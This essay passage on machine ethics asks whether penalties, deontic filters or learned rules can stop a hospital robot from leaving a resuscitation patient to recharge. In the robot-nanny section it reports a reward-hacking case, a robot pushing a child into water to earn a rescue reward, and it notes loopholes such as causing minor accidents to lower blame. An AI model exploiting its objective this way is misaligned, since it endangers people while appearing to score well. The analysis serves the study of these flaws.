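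Broome denies that they are. On his view, treating B unfairly harms B, and that harm belongs in the description of the outcome, just as we would distinguish getting a kidney honestly from getting it by fraud. If the unfairness lowers an outcome's value by 5, giving the kidney to A without a toss is worth 95 and the toss is worth 100, so an agent who maximises expected utility will toss the coin. Broome has a separate theory of fairness, so he didn't invent this harm merely to rescue the formula. Piller says in *Treating Broome Fairly* that critics have generally misunderstood the basic structure of that theory.

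Bradley and Stefánsson agree that outcomes need careful description, but doubt that this settles the matter. They ask exactly how we should redescribe the outcomes, and whether we can do so without contradiction. One difficulty is that the proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem compares gambles with outcomes the agent gets for certain. It is hard to treat "A receives the kidney after a fair toss" as such an outcome, because if A was bound to receive the kidney, the toss wasn't fair.

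Others explain the preference for the toss by changing the decision theory. Stefánsson (2015) develops a theory in which the value of what happens can depend on what might have happened instead, so that B's death is less bad if B could have received the kidney. Bradley and Stefánsson also consider whether a half chance of a kidney could be worth more than half as much to a patient as a certain one. If a certain kidney is worth 100 and a half chance is worth 55 to each patient, the toss provides 110 in total, while giving A the kidney provides 100. But patients who dislike risk may value a half chance at less than 50, in which case this reasoning counts against the toss.

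A more basic objection is that B gains nothing from a coin toss that B loses. In *Against Fair Chances*, Eyal argues against both Diamond and Broome that fairness doesn't apply to the distribution of chances at all. If he is right, expected utility theory's indifference is correct, and a hospital that tosses a coin needs some other reason to do so, such as preventing staff from choosing their favourites.

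### How the recharge case differs

In the recharge case, unlike the kidney case, tossing a coin would save fewer lives on average than the best option. In the worked example, staying saves 0.9 lives on average and leaving saves 1.26, so tossing a coin between them saves 1.08, which is 0.18 fewer than leaving. The toss would give the patient in R1 a 0.45 chance of rescue and each later patient a 0.315 chance. Someone who prefers a toss when nothing else is at stake need not accept that loss. Fairness doesn't clearly favour staying either, since staying gives the two later patients no chance of rescue, just as leaving gives the patient in R1 no chance. If all three were equally likely to fall ill first, a kind of lottery has already taken place.

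The recharge case also doesn't depend on fanaticism, so someone can reject every gamble in Wilkinson's article and still think the robot should recharge. The later emergencies each have a probability of 0.7, far higher than any probability a sensible designer would ignore, and the robot can save at most two lives. If it leaves, it has a 0.86 chance of saving somebody, whereas if it runs the experiment, it is almost certain to save nobody.

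For the same reason, an ordinary bound on utility doesn't keep the robot in R1. With the designer's function, saving two people scores almost exactly twice as much as saving one, because both numbers are tiny compared with a million. To find out how low the bound would have to be, we can leave out the penalty for a flat battery. If the robot leaves, it has a 0.47 chance of saving exactly one later patient and a 0.40 chance of saving both:

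EU(stay) = 0.9 × U(1)

EU(leave) = 0.47 × U(1) + 0.40 × U(2)

Staying has the higher expected utility only if the second life adds less than about 9 per cent of the value of the first. With the earlier penalty of 20 for a flat battery, the robot would leave even if the second life added nothing.

To make the second life count for so little, the designer would have to replace the million in the function with about 0.2. Saving everyone on Earth would then be worth only 1.2 times as much as saving one person. The robot would stay in R1, but it would also choose a 0.9 chance of saving one patient over a 0.74 chance of saving the whole hospital.

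## Can a better utility function prevent it?

A designer can keep the robot in R1 by penalising it for leaving a patient. The penalty has to apply to what this robot does now, because a robot that tries to reduce the total number of abandoned patients will still leave. With that restriction, the utilities are far from measuring how good an outcome is.

### A penalty for leaving a patient

In the worked example, treating the patient in R1 has an expected utility of 70 and charging has 126. Suppose the designer subtracts 60 if the robot leaves a patient it could have treated:

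EU(charge) = 126 − 60 = 66

The robot now stays, but only just. If the chance of each later emergency were 0.73 instead of 0.7, charging would be worth 71.4 and the robot would leave again. With a penalty of *k*, charging wins when the expected number of later emergencies, *n*, is greater than

1 + (*k* − 20) / 90

| Penalty for leaving | Charging wins when *n* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 |
| 60 | 1.44 |
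| 110 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 11.9 |
| 10,000 | 111.9 |

If the two later patients can each have only one emergency, *n* is at most 2, so any penalty over 110 keeps the robot in R1 whatever the probabilities. This refutes the stronger reading of Baum and colleagues' claim about "any assignment of utilities", which is that no choice of numbers would make the robot stay.

A bigger ward requires a bigger penalty, and a big penalty causes mistakes in other cases. Suppose the patient in R1 has only a 1 per cent chance of surviving. Treating is then worth 0.01 × 100 − 20 = −19. With a penalty of 150, charging is worth −24, so the robot stays and strands itself, even though the patient will almost certainly die. The designer can avoid this by making the penalty proportional to the patient's chance of rescue. But a proportional penalty, set at 60 for a patient with a 0.9 chance, is equivalent to counting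 the life in R1 as 1.67 lives elsewhere.

### When every abandonment counts

So far the penalty has applied only to the patient in R1. If the robot strands itself, the later patients also go without help, and a designer who thinks it bad to leave patients untreated may want to penalise that too. Staying then incurs 1.4 penalties on average, and leaving incurs one:

EU(treat) = 70 − 1.4 × 60 = −14

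EU(charge) = 126 − 60 = 66

A larger penalty won't stop the robot from leaving. With a penalty of *k*, charging now has the higher expected utility when *n* is greater than (70 + *k*) / (90 + *k*). This threshold is 0.87 when *k* is 60 and approaches 1 as *k* grows. Raising the value of a life had the same effect.

The designer might penalise only walking away from a patient within reach, since a robot stuck in a hallway abandons nobody, but this penalty can still favour abandoning a patient. Suppose a second robot on the ward will walk away from two patients tonight unless the first robot leaves R1 now to bring it a battery. If each such act carries a penalty of 60, whichever robot commits it, the total is 60 if the first robot leaves and 120 if it stays. Judged by the penalties alone, the first robot should abandon its patient to prevent two abandonments.

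Many people believe you must not kill an innocent person even to stop someone else from killing two. Philosophers call such a prohibition an agent-centred restriction, or a deontic constraint. Robert Nozick called the alternative a "utilitarianism of rights", a term Brown discusses in *Consequentialize This* (2011). Under this view, you should minimise violations of rights, so you may kill one person to prevent two killings.

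### This robot, at this moment

To reproduce a restriction, the designer has to penalise the robot only for abandoning patients itself. This makes the value agent-relative, because the same outcome gets a different score depending on which robot is deciding. With this change, the first robot no longer leaves R1 in order to stop the second robot from abandoning its patients.

The robot may still leave a patient now to keep itself from leaving more patients later. Hammerton (2020), in *Deontic Constraints are Maximizing Rules*, describes a case with the same structure. Sylvia has made comparable promises to three friends. Her promise to César is due now, and her promises to Asha and Beth are due next week. She can keep either her promise to César or the other two, but not all three. If she must minimise her own promise-breaking over time, she should break her promise to César, but if she must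 minimise the promise-breaking she does at each moment, she should keep it.

Only the second rule would make the robot in R1 stay if staying meant having to walk away from two patients tonight. *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* reaches a similar conclusion about killing one person to prevent oneself from killing five. It rejects the view that agents may violate a constraint to minimise their own violations, and defends constraints that are relative to both the agent and the time.

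However, a penalty tied to the present moment makes the robot's preferences change predictably over time. Suppose that at noon the robot can foresee the emergency in R1 at two o'clock. The penalty doesn't count at noon, because the robot wouldn't leave until two, so leaving scores higher than staying, 126 to 70. At two the penalty counts, and staying scores higher, 70 to 66. If a technician offered at noon to delete the penalty, a robot that maximised its noon utilities would accept. A penalty that counts all the robot's abandonments equally, whenever they happen, avoids this instability, but it allows the robot to abandon one patient now to avoid abandoning two later.

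Hammerton adds that a rule about the present moment is incomplete. If Sylvia could easily do something today that would keep her from breaking a promise tomorrow, the rule wouldn't require it, so she would need a further rule about the future.

Penalising each robot for its own acts also causes trouble when there are several robots. Suppose each of two robots can leave one patient now to spare the other from having to leave two patients later. A robot that leaves now lowers its own score by 60 and improves only the other's score, so neither does. Each then has to leave two patients and loses 120, when each would have lost only 60 if both had left one patient earlier. *Non-Compliance Shouldn't Be Better* (2019) objects to agent-relative consequentialism on these grounds, arguing that a moral theory must not imply that everyone would have more reason to prefer the world in which all of them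 acted wrongly.

The objection is especially awkward for a hospital, because it is responsible for both robots. Schuessler (2020) argues that deontological ethics is best characterised by agent-relative accountability. On that view, it is natural for a nurse to distinguish her own acts from a colleague's, but the hospital has to answer for what all its robots do, on every shift. If the penalty is meant to measure what the hospital is accountable for, it should count every robot's abandonments, and then the robot in R1 should leave its patient to prevent two other abandonments.

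### An unlimited penalty

Enough lives at stake will outweigh any finite penalty, so a designer who never wants the robot to leave might make the penalty infinite. But the penalty would have to apply only to this robot's present act. If it applied to every patient who went without treatment, leaving R1 would have an expected utility of minus infinity, but so would staying, because there is a 0.91 chance that at least one later patient will need help. The robot could not then choose between leaving and staying by comparing their expected utilities.

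Even an infinite penalty for the robot's own present neglect fails when the robot doesn't know what its patients need. Suppose all three patients call at once, and each request has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being for a resuscitation. Whichever call the robot answers, it risks neglecting a patient whose heart has stopped. A tiny chance of an infinite loss is still an infinite expected loss, so every option scores minus infinity. Baum and colleagues consider infinite weights for some moral principles, and note that these could bring back true moral dilemmas, in which no option is permissible.

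### Turning moral rules into rankings

Building a moral rule into the value of outcomes is called consequentialising. In an article that Brown quotes, James Dreier described the method, which is to include in an action's consequences whatever features of the action a moral theory treats as relevant. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. If the prohibition is absolute, outcomes are ranked first by their broken promises, and other considerations only break ties. Such a ranking conflicts with the continuity axiom, as absolute priority for the patient did in R1, so ordinary utilities cannot represent it.

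In *Consequentializing moral theories*, Portmore (2007) argues that any plausible nonconsequentialist theory can be treated this way, and he developed the approach in his book *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011). He explains its appeal in Daily Nous' *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, where he says that agents should first learn how to rank the worlds they could bring about, and then bring about the highest-ranked one. On his account, that is the world the agent ought to prefer, which need not be the best one from everybody's point of view.

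Dreier (1993) argues in *Structures of normative theories* that the distinction between agent-neutral and agent-centred theories matters more than the one philosophers were debating, between consequentialist and nonconsequentialist theories. The recharge case supports this view, because whether the robot leaves depends on whose abandonments it counts, its own or everyone's, and not on whether the result is called a utility or a duty.

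In his article, Brown replies to philosophers who think every moral theory can be consequentialised. If they were right, he argues, consequentialism would be empty, because "maximise the good" would mean no more than "do what is right". He defines a theory as consequentialist if the right acts are always those that lead to the best available world, according to a single complete ranking of worlds. He then proves that a theory fits this definition only if it meets three conditions.

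- Agent neutrality: if two agents face the same set of possible worlds, the same choices are right for both. Restrictions break this condition. Given one world in which only you violate a right and another in which only I do, I should choose the first and you should choose the second.
- No moral dilemmas: some choice is always right. A theory with several absolute prohibitions can break this condition, because an agent may be unable to obey all of them.
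- Dominance: if one option is right and another is wrong, the second can't become right in a different choice where the first is still available.

Brown illustrates the third condition with a theory on which an option is right when it provides at least 80 per cent of the greatest available well-being. If the options are worth 120, 100 and 80, the last is wrong because it falls short of 96. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the option worth 80 becomes right, although the one worth 100 is still available. Limited aggregation also violates dominance, so no fixed set of scores could reproduce its choices.

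Brown also considers letting the good differ from person to person. Two runners in a race both want to win, but each wants a different result, and perhaps everyone ought to maximise "respecting rights" in the same way, each for themselves. He objects that many rankings would then fit the same theory, because nothing settles how one agent's outcomes compare with another's. In his view, such theories give each agent a separate thing to maximise, so there is no single good.

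This matters less to an engineer than to a philosopher. The designer of one robot needs a ranking for that robot only, and need not settle how it compares with anyone else's. The designer also doesn't want a robot for which every option is forbidden. Dominance is an obstacle only for a designer who wants a rule like limited aggregation. Brown also sets uncertainty aside and ranks only the worlds that would actually result. A robot that maximises expected utility needs a measure of how much better one outcome is than another, so a moral rule that passes his three tests may still not work in its calculations.

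### How far the claim holds

Baum and colleagues are right about utilities that value people impartially. For any such function that depends only on how many patients the robot saves, and never scores a larger number lower, someone can describe a ward in which the robot leaves. With three later patients instead of two, a charged robot has about a 0.95 chance of saving at least one of them, compared with a 0.9 chance of saving the patient in R1. The robot therefore leaves even if the function gives almost no value to a second life.

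The claim fails for utilities that depend on the history of a choice and on who made it. Designers choose what a state of the world includes, so they can include whether this robot has just left a patient it could have saved. If the penalty for leaving is finite, the robot will still leave when enough other patients need it. But if a hundred later patients were certain to die without the robot, few people would insist that it stay, so its leaving then is hardly an objection. To make it one, Baum and colleagues would need to defend an absolute duty to stay, which they don't do.

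Some philosophers doubt that the value has to be agent-relative. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, argues that there are agent-neutral versions of deontology. Hammerton reports one formulation, on which everyone must ensure that nobody breaks a promise in order to prevent others from breaking more. A designer could similarly penalise any robot that abandons a patient in order to prevent more abandonments, but one robot could still incur this penalty to stop two others from incurring it. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, also maintains that agent-neutral value is consistent with agent-centred constraints. Even if he or Dougherty is right, the utility function would have to depend on how patients came to be left, as well as how many survived.

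### Whether the numbers still guide anyone

Someone first decided that the robot should stay when 1.4 later emergencies were expected, then chose a penalty of 60 to make it stay. A utility function built this way can't show that staying is right, because it assumes so. Brown defines consequentialism as the claim that the right acts and the best outcomes coincide, so that it doesn't claim to explain anything.

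A designer can still learn something from it. Suppose the hospital is sure that the robot should stay in the original case and leave when both later patients are certain to need resuscitation. The first verdict requires a penalty above 56 and the second a penalty below 110. Any penalty in that range also determines what the robot does in cases nobody has discussed, such as a patient with a 0.6 chance of survival or a ward with five beds. If some of those choices seem wrong, the hospital has found a conflict between its own judgements. But the two verdicts don't determine whether the robot should leave when 1.6 emergencies are expected. It leaves if the penalty is 60 and stays if the penalty is 100, and choosing between those numbers requires another moral judgement.

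The penalty would be more useful if someone could estimate its size without first deciding what the robot should do. A hospital could estimate the penalty for lost trust this way, by surveying patients. Measuring the wrong done to the patient in R1 seems much harder, just as it was hard to say how much Broome's harm of unfairness should lower the value of an outcome.

A finite penalty can also amount to a rule. In *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, Portmore discusses a constraint under which an agent may take a chance *n* of killing an innocent person only if doing so saves at least *n* × 1,000 lives. In his example, Paola could spin a wheel that is certain to save 499 people but has a 0.5 chance of killing a bystander. The constraint forbids this because she would have to save 500. A utility function that scored each life saved at 1 and the killing at −1,000 would give the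 same answer, since the expected utility of spinning would be 499 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −1.

Portmore nevertheless distinguishes the two approaches, because only someone who accepts the utility function weighs the killing against other aims. An observer who saw only Paola's choices couldn't tell which approach she was using. The difference matters in practice to a designer, who has to explain the robot's behaviour to patients and check it in advance. The rule "Never leave a patient unless more than 1.44 emergencies are expected" is easier to inspect than a penalty of 60 among dozens of other numbers, but the rule gives the wrong answer when the success rate changes, unless somebody rewrites it.

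### The robot nanny

Adding rewards for good states can also give a robot new reasons to do wrong. *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction* (Yun, Oren and Croitoru, 2022) describes a robot nanny that gains utility when it rescues a child. The rescue is worth 0.5, and having the child in the water is worth −0.2. The penalty is smaller than the reward because a child in the water may not drown. Leaving a dry child alone is worth 0. A robot confident that it can swim well enough therefore gains 0.3 by pushing the child into a lake and pulling them out, and can gain another 0.3 by doing it again.

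Yun and colleagues respond by scoring whole histories instead of single states, and they try three ways of doing so. The first takes the mean utility of all the states in the history. The second ignores rewards, adds up the losses that come after the starting state, and divides by the number of bad states, including the starting one. The aim is to blame the robot only for what happens after the starting state. The third does the same but gives less weight to a bad state each time it recurs. The table shows the scores from each method when the child is already in the water at the start.

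| History | Mean | Blame | Blame, with repeats reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the water | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| In the water, rescued | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| In the water, rescued, pushed in | 0.03 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| In the water, rescued, pushed in, rescued | 0.15 | −0.1 | −0.05 |

Using the mean removes the gain from a second push, but a second push is still no worse than stopping after the first rescue. The mean also doesn't protect a child who starts out dry, because pushing and rescuing that child once gives a mean of (0 − 0.2 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.1, which is higher than the 0 for doing nothing.

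Both blame scores rank a second push as worse than stopping. But neither counts the first rescue in the robot's favour, so a history that ends with the child in the water scores the same as one that ends with the child safe. A care robot designed only to avoid blame in this sense would have no positive reason to resuscitate anybody.

Yun and colleagues list nine desirable properties for such scores and report results for eight of them. By their count, the mean has two, the simple blame score has five and the third score has six. None of the three satisfies increasing losses, which requires each further setback to count for more than the last. Two other properties are incompatible because one requires a history of a single state to score zero, while the other requires it to score that state's value.

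Even the count of six may be too high. One of the properties, non-recovery, is meant to ensure that nothing the robot does later can make up for a loss. But the blame scores are averages, so a robot could reduce its blame by causing further, minor accidents. If the starting state is bad and the next is worth −0.3, the score is −0.15. Adding a third state worth −0.01 raises it to about −0.10.

The penalty for leaving a patient has a similar loophole. If it applies only once the robot has entered the room, the robot's best option is to turn round in the hallway, where charging is still worth 126 and carries no penalty. Penalising every unanswered call for resuscitation would close the loophole. But a stranded robot also leaves an average of 1.4 calls unanswered, so the robot would again leave R1 to recharge.

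## Can fixed rules placed above the calculation prevent it?

A fixed rule can keep the robot in R1 without a penalty, because the robot calculates only after the rule has removed the option of leaving. Baum, Hermanns and Speith designed their deontic filter to do this. The filter works when the robot knows how urgent each request is, but on their ward the robot usually has to guess.

### How the deontic filter works

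Baum and colleagues build the filter from moral principles. Each principle has a condition, such as a patient needing resuscitation, and a ranking of the robot's options for when that condition holds. The designers also rank the principles themselves, and several can share a rank. At each decision, the robot follows four steps:

1. It finds the principles whose conditions hold in the present state of the world.
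2. It keeps the highest-ranked of these and ignores the rest.
3. It keeps the options that all the remaining principles put at the top of their rankings. These are the permissible options.
4. It compares the expected utilities of the permissible options and takes the best, choosing at random if there is a tie.

The third step can leave the robot with no options. Suppose two patients need resuscitation at once, and two equally ranked principles require the robot to go to different rooms. No option satisfies both, so the robot would stand still. Baum and colleagues therefore say that designers who want the robot to keep operating must choose principles that never clash in this way. They also mention a more lenient filter that keeps every option permitted by at least one of the top principles, which would let the robot go to either patient.

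For the ward, they suggest these rules:

- If the task is of high priority, the robot must answer the request.
- If the task is of low priority, and the battery would not cover both the task and the trip back to the charging station, the robot must charge.
- In all other cases, the robot may do either, and expected utility decides.

Resuscitation always has high priority, so in R1 the robot must respond. It never compares the 70 for treating with the 126 for charging, and further emergencies elsewhere make no difference. The second rule stops the robot from stranding itself to tidy a room. It doesn't reserve power for an emergency, but when both options are allowed, the expected utility calculation can still lead the robot to charge early.

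In the worked example, a robot that obeys the filter saves 0.9 lives on average instead of 1.26. If the same situation arose 25 times, the filter would lead to nine more deaths on average. The number of lives lost this way has no upper limit. If a hundred later patients were certain to need resuscitation, and a charged robot could reach them all, leaving would save 90 lives on average, but the filter would still keep the robot in R1 to save 0.9.

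The first rule depends on the task's priority, not its chance of success. Like a large fixed penalty, it would make the robot strand itself for a patient who was almost certain to die anyway. A hospital could write exceptions for such cases, but it would have to choose a threshold for each one, just as it had to choose the size of a penalty.

### Which rule to impose

The hospital needs a reason to accept that drawback, and "do no harm", the best-known rule in medicine, doesn't provide one. In *Designing robots that do no harm*, Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) argue that healthcare robots must at least avoid directly harming anyone, even to protect many others. They contrast this principle with maximising expected utility because the principle forbids killing one person to save five. But it treats causing harm as worse than allowing it, so it would probably let the robot leave R1.

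Their "Partnership Principle" gives a better argument for staying. Under it, people may work with an autonomous robot only if they reasonably believe it will not violate their own moral, ethical or legal obligations. Doctors have a duty not to abandon patients in the middle of treatment. If that duty applies in R1, a doctor can't escape it by assigning the patient to a robot that will leave.

However, the argument is only as strong as the doctor's own duty, and Hutler and colleagues say the principle is not self-evident and may not apply in every context. They also think robots should leave the most difficult ethical choices to trained people. They point out that nobody expects even a well-trained search-and-rescue dog to decide which of two people to save first.

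### When the robot doesn't know what the patient needs

Baum and colleagues describe a ward where the robot can't tell a request's priority from the call. Suppose a call comes from R2, and the robot has enough power for any one task there but not for the trip back. The filter requires it to answer if the patient needs resuscitation, but to charge if the patient wants the room tidied. The robot doesn't know which task the call is for, so it cannot apply the filter.

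Baum and colleagues deliberately made the principles depend on the facts. They think the facts determine what a robot ought to do, regardless of what it knows, and that laws and social norms work the same way. They admit that the filter needs perfect knowledge of the present state and perhaps of what will actually happen next.

For a robot without such knowledge, they replace the filter with a graph of weighted arguments. The robot lists every state of the world that is consistent with what it knows. For each state, and each principle that applies there, it forms an argument in favour of the options that the principle permits. The argument's strength is the probability of the state multiplied by the importance of the principle:

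Strength(option) = Σ P(state) × importance(principle)

The robot sums all the arguments that favour an option, adds the option's expected utility, and takes the option with the highest total. It also stores the graph so it can later explain its decision by listing the arguments and their strengths.

Suppose the importance of answering an urgent request is 100, and that of charging when the task is minor is 10. Let *p* be the probability that the call from R2 is urgent. If we leave expected utility aside, the strengths are:

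Strength(answer) = 100*p*

Strength(charge) = 10 × (1 − *p*)

The robot answers only if *p* is greater than 1/11, or about 0.09. If *p* is 0.05, charging scores 9.5 and answering scores 5, so the robot charges, although one in twenty such calls comes from a patient who needs resuscitation. Designers can lower the threshold by raising the importance of urgent requests. If they set it to 1,000, the robot answers when *p* is above 0.0099. If they make it infinite, the robot answers whenever there is any chance of an emergency, so it will often use the last of its power on a call that turns out to be a request to tidy a room.

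Baum and colleagues also considered running the new version in sequence, with moral arguments first and expected utility second. They rejected this because a negligible difference in moral strength could then exclude an option with a far higher expected utility. Adding the two numbers avoids that problem. In their example, one option has a moral strength of 18 and an expected utility of 3, and another scores 10 on both. The first option scores higher when the numbers are added, by 21 to 20, but the second would score higher if they were multiplied, by 100 to 54.

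But addition makes the choice depend on the units in which the designers measure utility. Suppose the robot in R1 is 99 per cent sure that the patient needs resuscitation. There is a 1 per cent chance that the patient only wants the room tidied, which would use just as much power and is worth nothing. The totals are:

Answer: 0.99 × 100 + (0.99 × 90 − 20) = 168.1

Charge: 0.01 × 10 + 126 = 126.1

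The robot stays when a life scores 100 and a flat battery scores −20. Changing these scores to 1,000 and −200 only changes the unit, which would make no difference to a robot that maximises expected utility alone. But this robot's totals become 790 for answering and 1,260.1 for charging, so it leaves. The designers therefore have to decide how much moral importance one unit of utility is worth, and the importance of a principle then works much like the penalties discussed earlier.

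A slight doubt can also bring back the option of leaving. If the robot is certain that the patient in R1 needs resuscitation, no argument favours charging, and the robot doesn't consider it. With 1 per cent doubt, there is an argument for charging with a strength of only 0.1, but that is enough to make charging a candidate, and the robot then counts its full expected utility. With the original units, the robot leaves once it expects more than about 1.87 later emergencies. So if both later patients were certain to need help, a 1 per cent chance that the patient in R1 wanted the room tidied would be enough to make the robot leave.

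Baum and colleagues introduced explicit rules partly because people want hard guarantees, but they acknowledge that the new version offers none. Nobody could verify in advance that the robot will attempt a rescue whenever there is the slightest hope, even if this drains its battery, because an improbable emergency can be outweighed by a much more probable minor task. They now claim that the robot will always be able to justify its choice by the reasons it had. They think this is enough in many settings, but not for systems such as autonomous weapons. For those, they would let the filter override every other consideration, even if this sometimes leaves the machine with no permissible option and it stops.

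### Absolute rules and uncertain facts

This difficulty extends beyond one particular design, and the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised it for moral theories in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Suppose it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, however many lives the killing would save. A skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop him only by shooting him. If he is doing it on purpose, he isn't innocent and you may shoot, but you can't be sure of his intent.

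A rule against killing innocent people could forbid shooting an attacker whenever there is any chance that he is innocent. It would then forbid far more than its supporters want, because there is nearly always some chance. The natural alternative is a threshold, so suppose you may shoot if the chance that the attacker is innocent is below 0.1. Two skiers on neighbouring slopes are each about to kill a different group of ten people, and each has a 0.06 chance of being innocent. You may shoot either of them. But if you shoot both, the chance that you kill at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.94², or about 0.12, so the rule forbids shooting both.

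The same thing happens on the ward. If the robot is allowed to refuse any request with less than a 0.1 chance of being an emergency, it can refuse a call from R2 at two o'clock and another from R3 at three when each has a 0.06 chance. But if the calls are independent, the chance that at least one is an emergency is about 0.12, so a plan to refuse both would break the rule.

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), Michael Huemer extends the problem to every theory on which one kind of reason always outweighs another. If the stronger reason counts only when it certainly applies, it will hardly ever matter, since people are rarely certain. If it counts whenever there is any chance that it applies, it becomes absurdly demanding. If it counts only above some probability in between, some pairs of actions will be permissible individually but forbidden together.

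A defender of thresholds can reply that a moral constraint protects each person individually. On this view, nobody on the ward faces more than a 0.06 chance of neglect, so no patient has grounds for complaint and the robot may refuse both calls. This removes the contradiction but lets the total harm grow without limit. Without breaking its rule, a robot could refuse a thousand such calls from a thousand patients and neglect an average of 60 emergencies.

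Another reply is to apply the threshold to the robot's whole policy, which must then keep the overall chance of neglecting an emergency below 0.1. The robot then has to answer at least one of the two calls. But a robot that works for years will receive so many calls that it could refuse hardly any. The hospital could instead limit the rate, for example to one neglected emergency in every thousand calls. That rule is workable for a ward, but by adopting it the hospital accepts some deaths in exchange for other benefits, which is what an absolute rule was supposed to prevent.

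Neither reply removes the sudden change at the threshold. When the chance of an emergency is 0.099, the robot compares expected utilities and may leave to help two later patients. At 0.101 it has to answer, even if a hundred patients are waiting.

### Rules learned from ethicists' verdicts

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson avoid absolute rules. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (2015), they argue that theories built on a single absolute duty, whether utilitarian or Kantian, all have exceptions. They start from what W. D. Ross called prima facie duties, each binding unless another duty overrides it. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty prevails in a particular case, but the Andersons use a computer program to infer a general principle from cases on which ethicists agree.

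The program gives each action a whole number for each duty, showing how far the action satisfies or violates that duty. To compare two actions, it subtracts one action's numbers from the other's. The learned principle consists of several clauses, each setting minimum values for some of these differences. One action is preferable to another if the differences meet every minimum in at least one clause.

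In one of their examples, a car can take control from its driver. Under one clause, the car should take over if this improves compliance with the speed limit by at least 1 and worsens the prevention of imminent harm by no more than 1. When a driver is speeding for no apparent reason, taking over scores +4 on speed and 0 on harm prevention, so the car intervenes. When the driver is rushing a passenger to hospital, taking over scores +2 on speed but −2 on harm prevention, so neither this clause nor any other gives the car a reason to intervene.

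The Andersons and the roboticist Vincent Berenz applied the method to an eldercare robot that has to keep its own battery charged. Their slides, *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, list six actions and seven duties. The table shows their scores for one situation, leaving out three duties on which every action scored 0. I added the totals in the last column.

| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Do good | Respect autonomy | Total |
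|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Remind the patient to take medication | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Engage with the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Warn the patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Notify an overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The robot reminds the patient. Reminding, charging and looking for a task all total −1, so the totals alone could not have decided between them. The learned principle breaks the tie, in this situation by putting a commitment to the patient above the robot's readiness for later work. People who want the robot to stay in R1 have this kind of priority in mind, though here only a dose of medicine is at stake. Charging still counts as a duty in its own right, and the robot could choose it if the scores were different.

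*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), describes versions of the system in a simulated and a physical robot. The group also tested principles learned this way, in four domains, by giving five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88 per cent. This figure probably overstates how well the method handles new cases, because 60 per cent of the questions came from cases the program had learned from, and one of the ethicists worked on the project.

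It is hard to say what such a robot would do in R1. Its scores are degrees, not probabilities, so whoever assigns them must decide how much a 0.7 chance of a later emergency adds to the duty to stay ready. Anderson and Anderson also hold that machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists have reached no consensus. Ethicists disagree about the recharge case, so by that standard the hospital would have to arrange for a person, rather than the robot, to make the choice.

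### Rules learned from a judge

Some of the Saarbrücken researchers later built the deontic filter into reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) use a small grid world with two shores and a narrow bridge. The agent must deliver a package to the other side. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent walks into someone on the bridge, it pushes that person into the water.

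The agent follows two rules in this world. If somebody is on the bridge, it should wait, and if somebody is drowning, it should rescue them. Rescue ranks higher, but the agent drops the waiting rule only when it can't obey both. The 2019 filter would ignore a lower-ranked principle whenever a higher one applied, even if the agent could obey both.

The agent can learn these rules from correction, so its designers don't have to write them in advance. A "moral judge", who may be a person or a program, watches the agent and, when it makes a mistake, states what it should have done and the reason. The agent then adds the reason to its rules or changes their order.

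The 2024 paper reports no tests, but Lisa Dargasz ran some for her master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025). She compared an agent that followed the ranked rules with one that maximised a single weighted sum of rewards for delivering the package, rescuing people and not pushing them. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs, and the agents delivered the package in every run. In the last two rows, every run began with a conflict between the two rules, a collision had a 0.5 chance of pushing someone into the water, and a person in the water had a fixed chance of drowning at each step.

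| Agent and setting | Runs with someone in the water | Rescues | People pushed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked rules, no randomness | 631 | 631 | 44 |
| Weighted rewards, no randomness | 874 | 874 | 0 |
| Ranked rules, 0.1 chance of drowning per step | 1,000 | 761 | 456 |
| Ranked rules, 0.3 chance of drowning per step | 1,000 | 413 | 450 |

In the setting without randomness, the agent that maximised reward did better. It had learned that it could wait for the person on the bridge to move and still reach the drowning person in time. The agent with ranked rules pushed someone in all 44 runs where the rules conflicted, although it had time to wait.

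Dargasz argues that the maximising agent had learned quirks of its training world that a real rescuer could not rely on. For example, it waited at the spot where a person always fell in. When she moved that spot, it made only 61 rescues in 791 runs with someone in the water. The agent with ranked rules also did badly, with 99 rescues in 396 such runs. Its ranking still applied, but its skill at reaching people didn't carry over. This agent was easier to repair, though, because she had to retrain only the part that carries out rescues.

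The last two rows show the drawback of ignoring probabilities. With a 0.3 chance of drowning at each step, the agent pushed more people into the water than it rescued. If the person on the bridge would have moved after one step, waiting would have meant about 124 fewer rescues out of 413, and up to 450 fewer people pushed. With a 0.1 chance, it would have meant about 76 fewer rescues out of 761, and up to 456 fewer people pushed. Whether waiting is better depends on how dangerous a push is, since the agent can pull the person it pushed out of the water. But the agent can't make this comparison, because its rules don't include probabilities.

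Dargasz defends the ranking on the grounds that the judge who taught it did not know how long a drowning person would survive. She also sees an advantage in leaving probabilities out, because an agent that maximises reward might reverse its behaviour when the chance of drowning rises from 0.1 to 0.11, a change that probably has no moral significance. However, she accepts that a large enough change in probability should arguably affect which duty comes first, and leaves how it should do so to later work.

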